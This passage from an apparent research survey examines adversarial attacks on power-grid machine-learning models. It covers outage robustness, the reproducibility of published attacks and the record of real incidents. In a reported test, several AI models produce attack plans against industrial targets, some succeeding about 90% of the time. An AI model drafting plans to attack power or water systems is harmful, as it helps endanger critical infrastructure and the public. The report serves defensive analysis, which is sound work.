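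The researchers trained or obtained five versions of two model designs for simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. None of the training data included a grid with a missing line. For each test case, they disconnected one line at random and calculated the true currents with the conventional method, which handles a missing line with almost no error.

After a line was lost, the average squared error rose in all ten comparisons, by between 8 and 70 times. Because the errors are squared, a 70-fold increase means that the typical error grew about eightfold, which is still large for an event that every grid must be able to withstand. On the 118-bus grid, the version with the lowest error when every line was in service, 0.113, had the largest increase, to 7.897. Another version started at 0.594 and rose only to 4.536. A buyer who compared the two on an undisturbed grid would have chosen the one that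 did worse after a line was lost.

Including some outages in the training data removed most of the extra error that outages caused on the 14-bus grid. When about 10% of the training cases had a missing line, errors on new outage cases fell to between 0.067 and 0.122, close to the errors on the complete grid. With 1%, errors were between 0.137 and 0.358. Dogoulis and colleagues find this encouraging for larger grids, where many more combinations of outages are possible. But the 14-bus grid has only 20 lines and transformers, so the training data probably included each outage many times. A developer can't include every combination of outages in the training data for a grid with thousands of lines.

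A control agent can instead test its proposed actions against outages while it runs. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a version of its agent that simulates each candidate action both with all lines in service and with single lines missing. If every simulated outage leads to an overload, the agent chooses the action that works best without an outage. The check does not simulate the outage of one line whose loss always starts a chain of failures within three steps. Like other simulated checks, this one depends on accurate readings.

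Changes in the grid make wrong model outputs more likely in general, but they can help or hinder a particular attack. A perturbation computed for last month's grid may no longer work, and false data based on an old wiring plan may trigger the residual alarm. But an attacker who waits for a maintenance outage may find that the model is already making large errors and that operators expect unusual results.

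### How many attacks other researchers could repeat

The laboratory figures may also be wrong. Sánchez Collado and colleagues tried to run the published code for the 34 studies in the survey, but only six (18%) had shared any. An earlier review of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences found code for 39%.

Only one of the six code bases, the one containing the feature-only attack on the Modbus detectors, ran without changes. Its results matched the published ones, but it came from Sánchez Collado's own research group.

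Chen, Tan and Zhang's code for attacking forecasts of Swiss demand lacked a data file. Tian and colleagues' code for attacking power-quality classifiers lacked a file containing one of the universal perturbations and no longer worked with current software libraries. Another code base depended on data in cloud storage that was no longer accessible. One ran after several repairs but gave slightly different results.

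Code that doesn't run isn't evidence that a result is false. Sánchez Collado later trained a classifier on Tian and colleagues' signals and reached 98.15% accuracy without an attack, close to their 98.46%. This confirms only that the target model works as described, not how often their attacks succeed.

Success rates are especially hard to trust without code, because they depend on details that papers often leave out, such as how the developer scaled the inputs. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which pushes the published rates up.

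Several independent groups have fooled different kinds of energy models with different methods, and it would be surprising if all of them had made mistakes. So it is reasonable to believe that these models have exploitable weaknesses, but not to treat a published success rate of 90% as the probability that an attack on a particular utility would work.

### The record of real incidents

All the attacks on energy models in these studies used recorded data, simulations or laboratory equipment, and none was tried on an operating grid. Among these studies, the best evidence about real incidents comes from Sánchez Collado's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and misuse.

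The analysis used a language model to search almost 800 records for connections with energy. The dissertation lists the six most relevant:

- poor performance by robots that assembled batteries at a Tesla factory
- a smoke alarm that could silence itself by mistake
- fraudsters who imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive
- a faked video of Belgium's prime minister calling for climate action
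- a video site that recommended climate misinformation
- an algorithm that gave discounts on utility bills to wealthy customers in Portland, Oregon

None of them is an adversarial-input attack on a grid model. The voice fraud comes closest to a deliberate attack on an energy company, but it deceived a person rather than a model.

This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The latest of the six entries dates from October 2024. In a separate test on 200 descriptions of cyber incidents, the language model identified only 77 of the 100 that involved energy, so it may have missed relevant records in this database. A victim might also mistake a deliberately distorted forecast for an ordinary bad one and never report it.

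Conventional intrusions into energy companies are well documented. Sánchez Collado lists attacks on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 and December 2016, and describes a May 2023 campaign in which intruders broke into 22 Danish power companies through a flaw in their security equipment. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruders had to fool a trained model, so these incidents should be counted separately from adversarial input attacks. However, they show that attackers can obtain the kind of access that many laboratory tests assume.

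Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that the laboratory of Saman Zonouz, who studies power system security, has shown in several studies that manipulated data can trick AI systems, but it gives no example from a working grid. Zonouz argues for a grid that can keep operating safely even when an AI system fails or an attacker takes control of it. This is a sensible aim, since nobody knows how often such attacks occur.

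AI is also making conventional intrusion easier to plan. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best from outside the United States succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

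The models in these tests, which Frenos didn't name, planned conventional attacks but did not carry them out, so the results don't show that AI has made adversarial inputs more common. They do weaken one reassuring assumption, that few people have the skill to reach the meters and networks that laboratory attackers control from the start. Frenos's co-founder also told Sabin that AI could map an industrial network quietly and without a human intruder's time limits, which would make long observation easier too.
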